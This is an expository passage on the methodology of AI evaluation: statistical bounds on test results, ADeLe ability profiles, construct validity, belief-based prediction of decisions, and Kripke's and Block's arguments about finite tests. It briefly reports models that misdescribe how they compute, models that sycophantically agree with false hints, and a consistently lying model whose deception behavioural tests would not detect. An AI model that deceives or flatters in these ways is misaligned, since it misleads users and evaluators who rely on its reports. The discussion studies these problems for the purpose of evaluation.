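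The same calculation gives an upper bound on the rate of ridiculous answers, and a direct argument leads to the same figure. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no ridiculous answers in *n* questions is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*, so testers who see none can rule out higher rates with 95% confidence. These are the bounds that Leyton-Brown and Shoham calculate for different sample sizes:

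| Questions | Lowest true mean after scoring 0.9 | Highest rate of ridiculous answers after seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.545 | 0.259 |
| 100 | 0.811 | 0.030 |
| 1,000 | 0.875 | 0.0030 |
| 10,000 | 0.892 | 0.00030 |

The system passes if the lower bound on its mean score reaches the passing grade and the upper bound on its rate of ridiculous answers is within the limit. It fails if the upper bound on its mean is below the passing grade or the lower bound on its rate of ridiculous answers is above the limit. Otherwise, the testers draw no conclusion and need more questions. Because either kind of failure is enough to fail the system, they allow each only half the total risk of failing it by mistake. With a mean score of 0.9 on 100 questions, they could fail the system on its mean only if the passing grade were above 0.962.

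Leyton-Brown and Shoham prove that the chance of a wrong conclusion is at most δ. If δ is 0.05, the method gives a wrong conclusion in at most 5% of tests. A particular system that passes doesn't necessarily have a 95% chance of meeting the standard, because that chance also depends on how plausible it was beforehand that the system would meet it. The guarantee assumes that the testers fix the number of questions in advance. If they keep adding questions until the system passes, they will reach wrong conclusions more often.

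Ruling out ridiculous answers takes far more questions than estimating the average. For a limit near 0.0005, just under 6,000 answers would be enough if none were ridiculous, and Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest 10,000 as a rule of thumb. Even with 10,000 answers, a single ridiculous one would raise the upper bound to about 0.00057, and the system would not pass. If people judge the answers at $10 each, 10,000 cost $100,000, and the testers have to pay again whenever the developer retrains the model. Sums are much cheaper to test because a program can check them.

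### How explanations reduce the number of questions

A good explanation can replace many answers. For example, if a student shows a correct method for long multiplication, the teacher does not need to set every possible problem. Leyton-Brown and Shoham apply this idea to procedures precise enough for someone else to follow, such as computer code, an equation or a lookup in a particular table.

In their example, half the questions in a domain are about multiplication and half are about literature. Once the system has supplied its procedure for multiplication, testers can work out how it would score on that half and spend all their questions on literature. Uncertainty about literature affects only half of the overall result, so the bounds are half as wide. Without the explanation, halving the uncertainty about an average would take about four times as many questions, because that uncertainty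 shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Halving the bound on the rate of ridiculous answers would take about twice as many, because that bound is 3/*n*, where *n* is the sample size. If a procedure that gives no ridiculous answers covered 90% of a domain, about 600 answers from the rest, none of them ridiculous, would give the same bound as 6,000 from the whole domain.

The saving depends on the assumptions that the system used the procedure it describes and that it would apply that procedure reliably to every question the procedure covers. Both can fail for language models. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of the last digit. When asked how it got 95, it describes the school method of adding the units and carrying the 1.

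In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) provide evidence against the assumption of reliable use. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. But when the models were asked for examples of concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the time. This shows that a good description of a concept is weak evidence that a model will apply it. The result does not refute Leyton-Brown and Shoham's method, because they would not count a definition as a procedure.

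Running the code instead of trusting the model to follow it makes both assumptions safer, but Bie and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes failed to use code when it had access to it, or copied the result incorrectly.

### What the bounds leave out

These bounds, like scores on held-back data, apply only to questions drawn from the tested distribution. If testers draw only five-digit sums, a 20-digit sum has probability zero under Δ. A system could then answer all 10,000 test questions correctly and give a ridiculous answer to every 20-digit question without violating any of the bounds.

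Rare cases within the distribution cause a similar problem. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) gives the example of 55555 + 44445, in which a carry passes through every column, and estimates that such cases make up 0.002% of five-digit sums. A model could get all of them wrong and stay far below a limit of 0.05% ridiculous answers. Yet an accountant who checks that two parts of a budget add up to exactly 100,000 often produces sums like this.

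To predict generalization in this framework, a forecaster needs a second distribution that describes the new cases. The forecaster states a probability that the system will meet the threshold on that distribution. Testers then draw questions from it and use the bounds to decide whether the system met the threshold. The bounds don't help the forecaster choose the probability, so the forecaster needs other evidence that performance will carry over, such as a measure of ability that has predicted results on different kinds of tests.

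### Replacing "this model understands addition"

Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, derive tests from what a system must do if it really follows the rules of addition. It should give the same answer to A + B and B + A, for instance, and it should not matter which symbols stand for the digits. Each such requirement suggests a prediction about new cases. Imagine a new model that gets 99% of random five-digit sums right with the prompt and measure described earlier, and no tools. Instead of saying that it understands addition, a forecaster could make these five predictions, each about 1,000 new questions:

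| Shift | Prediction | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Longer numbers | At least 95% of sums of two 20-digit numbers will be right | 60% |
| Other notations | At least 90% of five-digit sums will be right when letters replace the digits and the prompt includes a key | 30% |
| Word problems | Accuracy on five-digit sums will be no more than 2 points lower when the same sums appear in short stories | 90% |
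| False hints | The model will keep at least 98% of its right answers when a user endorses a wrong one | 80% |
| Error patterns | At least 75% of its mistakes on 40-digit sums will be misalignments or close carry errors | 70% |

The probabilities are invented, but earlier experiments give some idea of what to expect. Without code, every model that Bie and colleagues tested became less accurate as the numbers grew longer, so 99% accuracy on five-digit sums does not justify much confidence about 20-digit ones.

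The probability for other notations is low because Yan and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they replaced digits with letters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, got 99.81% of ordinary sums right but only 7.51% of the altered ones. Models trained to reason at length generally lost less accuracy, so a forecaster should give a higher probability if the new model was trained this way.

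A failure with letters may also come from translating the symbols rather than adding. De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Deception*, replaced digits and signs with words and found that the words' ordinary meaning can also interfere. In one prompt, the words "what is the capital of France, answer in one word" stood for 34825 + 6071. The older models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 always treated such prompts as calculations, but the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes answered the question about France or gave confused responses. To isolate the addition, testers could check separately whether the model can translate the symbols back into digits.

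When Yan and colleagues turned sums into word problems in everyday language, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, improved from 91% to 98% on five-digit numbers, though someone might expect the extra text to cause mistakes. Using the same sums in both versions ensures that only the wording changes.

The prediction about false hints tests whether a model keeps to an answer under social pressure. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) gave older Google models 2,500 false statements, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. All but the smallest model rejected nearly all of them. When the prompt added that the user, a mathematics professor in one example, agreed with the statement, the models tended to agree too. Further training on examples in which the user's opinion had no bearing on the truth largely removed this effect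 in the bigger models. Results may therefore depend heavily on how developers trained the model. They may also depend on whether the hint is absurd or differs from the true sum by a single digit, so the full prediction would have to specify the hint.

Error patterns can show why a model fails. Bie and colleagues found two common kinds of mistake. In a *misalignment*, the model shifts one number sideways, as if it were adding 123,456 to 5,555,550 instead of 555,555. They count an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits match a shifted sum, which would happen in only about 0.002% of random answers. In a *close carry error*, the digits in a column add up to 9 and the model carries a 1 anyway, or they add up to 10 and it fails to carry. It might answer 20 to 11 + 19. Together, these two kinds accounted for 62.9% of GPT-5's mistakes, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 92.4% of Gemini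 2.5 Pro's. A prediction about mistakes also needs a rule for when there are too few of them, such as canceling the prediction if the model makes fewer than 50.

Knowing what kind of mistake a model makes can also improve predictions about longer numbers. Bie and colleagues suggest that a model has the same small chance *p* of going wrong at every close carry. If it makes no other kind of mistake, it gets a sum with *n* close carries right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. About a fifth of columns involve a close carry, so a 20-digit sum has around 4 and a 75-digit sum around 15. If a model makes close carry errors in 4% of 20-digit sums, *p* is about 1%, and the formula predicts that it will avoid them in 0.99¹⁵, or 86%, of 75-digit sums. The assumption fitted Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 27B particularly well. Several other models were less likely to go wrong at the last close carry than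 the formula implies.

The five predictions are best kept separate because a single accuracy score can mix several different problems. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) makes this point about addition in very small language models. A model may have learned every rule for adding digits and still fail when the same numbers appear in a different layout. Separate results would show which change caused the failure.

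Suppose the predictions about longer numbers and other notations turn out false and the other three turn out true. The forecaster's Brier score is (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² + 0.2² + 0.3²)/5, or about 0.12. Someone so impressed by the 99% that they gave all five predictions a probability of 90% would score 0.33, worse than the 0.25 they would get by giving each one 50%. Five results from one model are too few to show that either person is a good forecaster, especially since one weakness can affect several results. They would need to make the same predictions about many models.

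## Abilities and beliefs as tools for prediction

A forecaster who expects a model to add 20-digit numbers because it can add five-digit ones is relying on two tasks being very similar. When a new task is less like anything the model has done before, the forecaster needs to know something about the model that carries over to it. With people, we use mental words for this, such as when we say that a colleague reasons well or believes that a client will pay, and we use them to predict how the colleague will act in new situations. This suggests a position between the prediction-only and structural ones, which is to keep words like "ability" and "belief" for AI systems wherever they improve predictions. One research project has tested whether abilities predict which questions a model will answer correctly, and another has tested whether beliefs predict what a model will decide.

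### How ADeLe rates questions and models

ADeLe ("annotated demand levels") is a method for comparing what a question requires with what a model can do. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues published it in *Nature* as *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2026). In a preprint with the same title (2025), they explain why average scores are not enough. For example, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, an American mathematics competition. This score does not show which AIME problems the model will miss, and it poorly predicts even the model's average on other mathematics tests.

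ADeLe rates each question on 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning and mind modelling, which means working out what others believe, want or feel. Five cover areas of knowledge, such as the natural sciences. The last two measure how unusual the question is, because a model may have memorized a familiar one, and how long a competent person would need to answer it, because a model has more chances to make a mistake on a question that takes longer. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess, and is 75% for a question with four options.

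The scales run from 0, for no demand, to "5 or above". The levels reflect how rare the necessary skill is among people. At level *l*, a sample of about 10*ˡ* people has more than a 95% chance of including at least one who answers correctly, so level 2 corresponds to 100 people and level 5 to 100,000. In one well-known puzzle, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. The puzzle might be level 4 for mind modelling and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

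GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 published benchmarks. It followed written instructions with three sample questions for each rating level. Five people also rated a sample of the questions and reached a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with that consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where researchers usually regard 0.7 as good.

To measure a model's ability in natural science, for example, Zhou and colleagues keep only the questions that demand at least as much natural science as anything else, which makes the model less likely to fail for some other reason. They then calculate its success rate at each level of demand for natural science and fit a falling S-shaped curve to the results. The model's ability is roughly the level at which the curve crosses 50%. Llama-3.1-405B, a 2024 model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science, so it should correctly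 answer about half of the questions at that level, more at level 3 and fewer at level 5.

Llama's average on these natural science questions was 62%. If testers included each level 5 question 500 times, the average would fall below 40%, but the model's ability would still be 4.3, because its success rate at each level would be the same. Repeating the procedure for all 18 scales gives an ability profile, which depends only on that model's own answers. Zhou and colleagues profiled 15 models and found that knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Models trained to reason at length did better on logic and mathematics, and more surprisingly on mind modelling, which only about 300 questions tested.

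### How well the ratings predict success

For each of the 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest to predict whether the model would answer a particular question correctly. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees. A tree might first check whether a question's demand for logic is above 3, and then whether its demand for mathematical knowledge is above 2. The forest receives only the 19 numbers for each question, not the text.

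They compared it with two predictors that use the text. One is a small language model that they trained further to predict success from the wording of a question. The other is a random forest that receives the average of the question's word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what words mean. The measure is AUROC, the chance that a predictor ranks a random success above a random failure. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect predictor scores 1. These are the preprint's averages over the 15 models, with more weight on models that got more questions right:

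| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned language model | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| Whole benchmarks left out of training | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

The Nature version gives almost identical figures for the demand ratings: 0.838, 0.811 and 0.747.

On familiar tasks, the demand ratings predict no better than the fine-tuned model, but they do better on questions from new sources. A predictor that uses the text can learn that certain words go with success in one benchmark, much as BERT learned that "not" went with correct warrants, and the pattern may disappear or reverse in another. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the word embeddings did slightly worse than guessing. The probabilities predicted from the demand ratings on those benchmarks differed from the actual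 success rates by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned model.

The ratings were much less reliable for reasoning models on unfamiliar benchmarks. From familiar tasks to unfamiliar benchmarks, the AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o, but from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Four of the other five reasoning models lost at least 0.13, while the nine remaining models each lost less than 0.10. Zhou and colleagues think predictions get worse on unfamiliar benchmarks mainly because the training questions, which come from only 20 benchmarks, leave out many combinations of demands. For the strongest models, they also blame a shortage of very hard questions. The model o1 got 84% of all the questions right and often succeeded even at level 5, so the data showed little about where it fails.

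This is a serious limitation, because today's leading models are far stronger than o1. *ADeLe*, a summary from Microsoft, whose researchers worked on the project, mentions that GPT-5 reasons better than standard models but does not report how well the method predicts GPT-5's answers. Zhou and colleagues propose adding a second set of scales, from 5 to 10 or above, for the hardest questions. Until someone tests these scales on current models, the published figures are evidence about an older generation.

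Microsoft also states that ADeLe predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. This figure seems to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88, which was measured on familiar tasks and is not the percentage of correct predictions.

### What the ability scales add

To check whether a cruder measure would predict almost as well, Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5. A forest trained on this rating alone reached an AUROC of 0.73 on familiar tasks and about 0.70 on both unfamiliar tasks and unfamiliar benchmarks. Using all 19 numbers instead raised AUROC by 0.11 on unfamiliar tasks but by only 0.05 on unfamiliar benchmarks, where forecasters need the most help.

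The exact choice of scales matters little. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the AUROC was 0.747 with all 19 numbers, 0.745 when Zhou and colleagues merged related scales to leave 11, and 0.742 when they kept only the six most informative. Some of the success also has little to do with mental abilities. A forest given only each question's unusualness, length and guessability reached 0.74 on familiar tasks, but 0.64 on unfamiliar benchmarks.

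The forests do not use the ability profiles at all. They learn directly which demands go with failure. To test the profiles, Zhou and colleagues used a formula that compares a model's ability *a* on each scale with the question's demand *d*:

*x* = 1/(1 + *e*^−(*a* − *d*))

This gives 0.5 when ability equals demand, and approaches 1 as ability exceeds demand. The formula then combines the values for all the scales, along with one for how guessable the question is, into a prediction:

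prediction = ((1/*n*) Σ *xᵢ*^*r*)^(1/*r*)

With *r* = 1, this is an ordinary average. Smaller values of *r* give more influence to the scales on which the model falls short. If there are only two scales, and the model is three levels above the demand for chemistry but three below the demand for mathematics, the values of *x* are 0.95 and 0.05, and their average is 0.50. With *r* = 0.25, the prediction is 0.28, which is more sensible because knowing a lot of chemistry does not make up for being unable to do the calculation.

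With *r* = 0.25, the formula reached an AUROC of 0.757, only slightly better than the single difficulty rating achieved on familiar tasks. The test was also lenient, because Zhou and colleagues estimated the abilities from the same set of questions, and 0.25 was the best of the three values of *r* they reported.

The profiles may be more useful for explaining results that seem to conflict. A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on the larger model's answers) scored close to 100% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It got 61.8% on the easy half of a newer test called OlymMATH and 13.3% on the hard half. Depending on which score they saw, someone might conclude that the model can reason or that it can't. Most of the easy OlymMATH problems are rated at about level 3 for the reasoning they demand, and most of the hard ones at level 4. The model's ability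 is near these levels, where its success rate falls most steeply. Zhou and colleagues therefore ask how much models can reason instead of whether they can. But they offered this explanation after the scores were known, so it is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would have been.

ADeLe also measures only models' abilities, but many safety decisions depend on how models tend to behave. In *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a secondary author on the ADeLe paper calls extending the method to these tendencies a particularly promising next step.

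### Three accounts of construct validity

A test labelled "reasoning" may measure something else. Zhou and colleagues found that a civil service examination meant to measure logical reasoning also made considerable demands on most of the other scales. Psychologists have long faced the same problem when testing people. They call an attribute such as reasoning ability a *construct*, because they cannot observe it directly and have to infer it from many measurements. A test has *construct validity* if it measures the construct it is supposed to.

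The label matters because of what people infer from it. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, points out that when we hear that a system can reason, we expect it to perform like a person who reasons well, including in related abilities that nobody has tested. He compares three accounts of what would justify this expectation.

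Denny Borsboom's 2004 account of validity is the most demanding. On this account, a test is valid only if the construct it is meant to measure exists and differences in that construct cause differences in the scores. A thermometer is valid in this sense because temperature exists and differences in it change the height of the mercury. For a reasoning test of language models to be valid, the models would need to have an internal reasoning ability, and differences in that ability would have to cause differences in their scores.

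Samuel Messick and Michael Kane argued that validity concerns what people conclude from a score and how they use it. If a hospital assigns work to a model because the model scored well on a medical exam, it needs evidence that exam scores predict performance on that work. It should also consider what happens if the model fails, but it does not have to prove that "medical ability" exists inside the model.

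Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed the oldest of the three accounts in 1955. They define a construct by its place in a *nomological network*, a web of expected relations to other constructs and to things we can observe. Freiesleben illustrates this with a leading theory of human abilities, which has three layers. The bottom layer consists of narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence or solving a syllogism. The middle layer consists of broad abilities, such as reasoning and working memory. The top layer is a general factor that explains why the broad abilities tend to correlate. "Reasoning" means whatever fits its place in this structure. A test of reasoning is valid if its scores relate to other scores as the theory predicts.

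The argument test on which BERT did well would be invalid under all three accounts. Cue words caused BERT's score, so the test fails Borsboom's condition. Messick and Kane would require the score to justify expecting BERT to handle other arguments, and it did not. Under a network for "understanding arguments", a high score should go along with success on the altered version of the test, but BERT did not succeed on that version.

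The accounts differ on measures that predict well but whose causes are unknown, such as ADeLe's abilities. Messick and Kane's approach fits the prediction-only position, because it lets researchers approve ADeLe for a particular purpose, such as deciding which model should handle a question, without settling what an ability is. Borsboom's fits the structural position, and by his standard ADeLe's abilities are unproven. Cronbach and Meehl's fits the middle position, because it gives mental words a definite meaning and lets researchers test claims that use them, but doesn't require anyone to find the abilities inside a model.

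Freiesleben prefers the network. He thinks Messick and Kane give too little help in working out what a word like "reasoning" means. He rejects Borsboom's account when it is applied to language models, because researchers studying the models' internal workings have mostly explained narrow things, such as how a model represents Paris or performs addition. This is a reason to doubt that Borsboom's standard can be met today, but the objection would no longer hold if researchers could explain broader abilities in the same way.

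Borsboom objects that few psychological terms belong to a network precise enough to identify them. Freiesleben answers that psychologists struggle to give the same people many tests, whereas researchers can easily give the same model many more. But researchers also need the relations between abilities to be reasonably stable. Zhou and colleagues describe two analyses of how language models' scores correlate. One found three underlying factors, and the other, done only months later, found a single general factor. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to the choice of models. If the network changes with each generation of models, the meaning of "reasoning" may change too, and conclusions about one generation may not apply to the next. ADeLe avoids part of this problem by measuring each model separately, but it therefore provides less information about how abilities are related.

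### Predicting decisions from a belief

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether belief is a useful construct. They gave nine language models 500 cases from each of three domains. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result.

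Each case had 16 separate prompts. Three asked for a probability, such as the probability that the patient had the disease, as a number, a range or a phrase like "somewhat likely". The other 13 asked for a decision, and twelve of these formed four matched sets of three. In one set, the first prompt tells the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%. The second offers a bet that wins 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise. The third says that missing a sick patient is four times as bad as screening a healthy one. A model that believes the probability is 30% should say yes to all three. The bet, for example, would win 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5 points on average. A model that believes it is 10% should say no to all three.

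Smolin and Wilder represent the model's belief about a case as a single hidden number *z* between 0 and 1. For each decision prompt *j*, the probability *P* of a yes depends on *z*:

ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = α*ⱼ* + β*ⱼ* ln(*z*/(1 − *z*)), with β*ⱼ* > 0

α*ⱼ* and β*ⱼ* together determine the belief at which the model switches from no to yes, and β*ⱼ* determines how sharply it switches. If the model switches at 20% and β*ⱼ* is 2, a belief of 30% gives a 75% chance of a yes. If β*ⱼ* is 10 instead, the chance is over 99%.

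Requiring β*ⱼ* to be positive ensures that *z* works like a belief, since greater confidence that a patient is ill can only make the model more likely to screen. Without restrictions like this, the result would mean very little, because one number with enough decimal places can encode any pattern of answers.

Smolin and Wilder fitted the equations on four fifths of the cases and tested them on the rest. They estimated *z* from a model's three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then estimated *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the answers about likelihood. For the most capable models, the predictions put 80% to 95% of pairs of answers in the right order and explained 60% to 90% of the variation. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate, and accuracy broadly increased with general capability. Adding a second hidden number did not improve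 the predictions.

They then tested whether the link between belief and decision carries over to new conditions. Instead of fitting a separate α*ⱼ* and β*ⱼ* for every prompt, they used one equation for all 12 matched decisions. It includes τ*ⱼ*, the threshold that the prompt implies, which is 20% for all three prompts in the example:

ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = α + β [ln(*z*/(1 − *z*)) − ln(τ*ⱼ*/(1 − τ*ⱼ*))]

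They fitted this to decisions framed in two of the three ways, for example as thresholds and costs, and used it to predict decisions framed in the third, as bets. They did the same across the three domains, and finally changed the framing and the domain together. When they estimated *z* from other decisions, the AUROC for the most capable models stayed close to 1, and the predictions explained about 60% to 80% of the variation. Weaker models became much harder to predict. The results were similar when they estimated *z* from the answers about likelihood, except that the predictions explained less of the variation when Werewolf was the new domain.

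This task is easier than ADeLe's because the forecaster can predict a decision about a new patient only after asking the model other questions about that patient. Only the rule that connects belief to decision carries over from other domains. The rule does not show whether the belief is true, so a model that is consistently wrong about kidney disease can be as predictable as one that is right.

A forecaster could ask the best models far fewer questions, because the numerical probability they stated when asked provided over 90% of the predictive power of all their other answers together. Weaker models' stated probabilities were less predictive. These models also often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision in another framing. Smolin and Wilder don't take this as proof that the weaker models have no beliefs, since their decisions still vary with *z*,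 but don't change at the thresholds given in the instructions.

A belief may also belong more to one conversation than to the model as a whole. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason five times about each of 30 cases per domain, and collected five probability estimates after each piece of reasoning. Typically, about half of the variation in a model's estimates for the same case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. A belief measured in a test may therefore differ from the one another copy of the model reaches when it reasons about the same case.

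### The intentional stance and the reality of beliefs

Smolin and Wilder connect their method with interpretationism. On this view, a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who developed the best-known version, distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. From the *physical stance*, we apply the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, we assume that it works as designed, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. From the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and expect it to act on those beliefs and desires. For example, a person playing chess against a computer can't trace its calculations but can expect it to take an undefended queen.

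The experiment tests only part of the intentional stance. Most of the decision prompts specify the threshold, payoffs or costs to use, so the results show little about the models' own preferences. Safety researchers often need to know those preferences, because an AI agent may have to act in situations its instructions do not cover.

Dennett thought beliefs could be useful for prediction without being imaginary. He compared them to centres of gravity, which nobody can find by cutting a chair open but which help us predict whether it will tip over. He later argued that beliefs are real patterns in behaviour, which let us describe and predict it far more efficiently than listing every detail would. By this standard, the most capable models in the study have beliefs, because one number summarizes 16 answers with fairly little loss.

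Borsboom's standard also requires *z* to correspond to something in the model that causes the answers. A model might form one estimate of a patient's risk in a similar way each time and base every decision on it. Or it might handle bets, thresholds and costs through separate processes that happen to give consistent answers in these cases. Both possibilities fit the same data, but separate processes could give inconsistent answers in an untested situation. To tell the two apart, researchers would need evidence from inside the model. For example, they could change the estimate and check whether all the decisions change with it.

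ADeLe shows why successful prediction does not prove that particular constructs are real. Sets of 6, 11 and 19 numbers predicted success on unfamiliar benchmarks almost equally well, which gives us little reason to treat any one set as the true list of a model's abilities. A realist can reply that transfer is better evidence than accuracy alone, because we would not expect a mere summary of old data to work in new conditions. This argument gives some support to attributing beliefs to capable models, where predictions transferred well. It gives less support to ADeLe's abilities, whose advantage over a simple difficulty rating shrank on unfamiliar benchmarks.

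A defender of the prediction-only position can use *z* without taking a side, as a statistic that summarizes some answers and predicts others. But some behaviour that worries safety researchers is defined by what a system believes. Smolin and Wilder note that deceiving someone means misleading them knowingly, and they hope their method can help show when such descriptions fit a model. The method could not do this for a model that lied consistently. If a model responded to all 16 prompts as though a sick patient were healthy, *z* would match the lie, and the equations would fit perfectly. A forecaster could then predict the model's next answer but would have no warning of what it might do when it no longer had a reason to lie.

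## Why passing finite tests leaves new cases open

A model that lies consistently can give the same answers as one that believes what it says, until it no longer has a reason to lie. Every prediction from behaviour faces a similar difficulty, because any finite record of answers fits many rules that give different answers in untested cases. This is the main philosophical objection to relying on behaviour alone.

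### Plus and quus

The best-known version comes from a 1982 book by the philosopher Saul Kripke, who drew it from remarks by Ludwig Wittgenstein. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) outlines the argument. Suppose you have only ever added numbers below 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic objects that the answer should be 5, because you have always used "plus" to mean a different function, *quus*:

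*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if *x* and *y* are both below 57, and 5 otherwise

Every sum you have ever done fits quus as well as it fits addition. The threshold doesn't have to be 57. You have done only finitely many sums, so the sceptic can always set it just above the largest number you have added.

Passing any finite test leaves open how a model will answer new cases. Suppose a model has answered 10,000 sums correctly. For any sum not in the test, and any number you choose, some rule gives the right answer to all 10,000 sums and your number for the new one.

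Kripke's sceptic argues that even if you had a perfect memory and complete knowledge of your own mind and behaviour, nothing in them would make it true that you meant addition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* points out that the sceptic is asking whether there is any such fact, not how we could know it. Kripke thought it intolerable to conclude that nobody means anything. On the solution he attributes to Wittgenstein, we may say that a person means addition if their answers agree with ours often enough. A forecaster doesn't need to settle whether there is a fact about meaning, but does have to predict the model's answer to 68 + 57 from its answers to smaller sums.

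### Block's table of conversations

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block made a related argument against the idea, inspired by Turing, that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to anything anyone says. He imagined a machine built for an hour-long typed conversation. Its programmers list every sequence of letters and spaces that a judge could type in that time, and store a sensible reply to each. The machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the stored reply. It would pass any one-hour test, but Block (2010) later wrote in an online comment that it has the intelligence of a jukebox.

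Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. He did not require this processing to resemble ours, and thought it would be chauvinism to deny Martians intelligence just because their minds worked differently. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the linguistic behaviour of Block's machine, not its internal processing, shows that it lacks intelligence.

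A forecaster needs to know what happens after the hour ends. A person who has talked sensibly for an hour can keep going, but the table has no entry for the 61st minute. A defender of the prediction-only position can correctly say that this is still a difference in behaviour, which a longer test would reveal. But nothing in the first hour would show the forecaster that a longer test was necessary.

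Nobody could build a machine that stores a reply for every possible conversation. There are 27¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴³, ways to type just 100 characters using 26 letters and a space, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber's *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) reports a calculation showing that a machine that only memorized its answers could pass a Turing test of no more than a few seconds, given the physical limits of storing and transmitting information. Passing a long, unpredictable test conversation therefore rules out pure memorization, but it doesn't rule out a system that combines some memorized answers with methods that work only within a certain range, which is a more realistic worry about language models.

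### Sums longer than the training data

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply Kripke's argument to out-of-distribution tests. A model's training data correspond to the sums you have already done. Testing longer sums adds more cases, but the total remains finite, so success still does not establish that the model has learned the rule. Barman and colleagues also suspect that some tests described as out-of-distribution are so close to the training data that passing them shows very little.

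They trained small language models to add numbers up to a certain length, and then tested them on slightly longer ones. These are the percentages of sums that four models got exactly right:

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Up to that length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
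| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |

The four models range in size from 135 million parameters to 7 billion, with Lucie the largest. Llama reliably added 15-digit numbers but got about one in a thousand sums right with 16- or 17-digit numbers. Real systems can therefore behave a little like quus, agreeing with addition up to some threshold and departing from it afterwards.

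Kripke's argument does not explain this collapse, because it applies equally to a pocket calculator, which shows no such collapse. The experiment is evidence about models trained in a particular way, and the philosophical argument would be just as strong if every model had passed. Longer sums also test two abilities at once, because a model has to represent the longer numbers before it can add them. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not fully separate the two abilities.

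### Tests of abstraction and recursion

Barman and colleagues want tests that examine more than final answers. They focus on two capacities they consider essential for general rules. *Abstraction* means replacing particular values with variables to get a function that works for other values. *Recursion* means applying a procedure to its own results as many times as a problem requires.

The test of abstraction used 214 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and paired each with a new problem that had a different story and different numbers. In one original problem, Janet gets 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model has to express her daily income as (*a* − *b* − *c*)*d*. It then has to use its own formula to calculate the income of a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks, keeps 89 and 53 of them for other purposes and sells the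 rest for $17 each. The answer is 205 × $17 = $3,485.

Two Alibaba models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B, did almost equally well when they solved the second problem directly, getting 91.6% and 90.2% right. When they had to find and use a formula, Qwen3-32B got 86.9% right and Qwen3-8B only 72.0%. A forecaster who saw only the direct scores would have missed this difference.

The scores fell much further when the largest number in each problem had 13 digits. Qwen3-32B dropped to 43.5%, and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B fell from 59.3% to 2.3%, although it still found the right formula for over 85% of the original problems. This is stronger evidence about calculation than about abstraction. When Qwen3-32B tried the problems with the same large values but without first writing a formula, it did hardly any better, at 45.3%.

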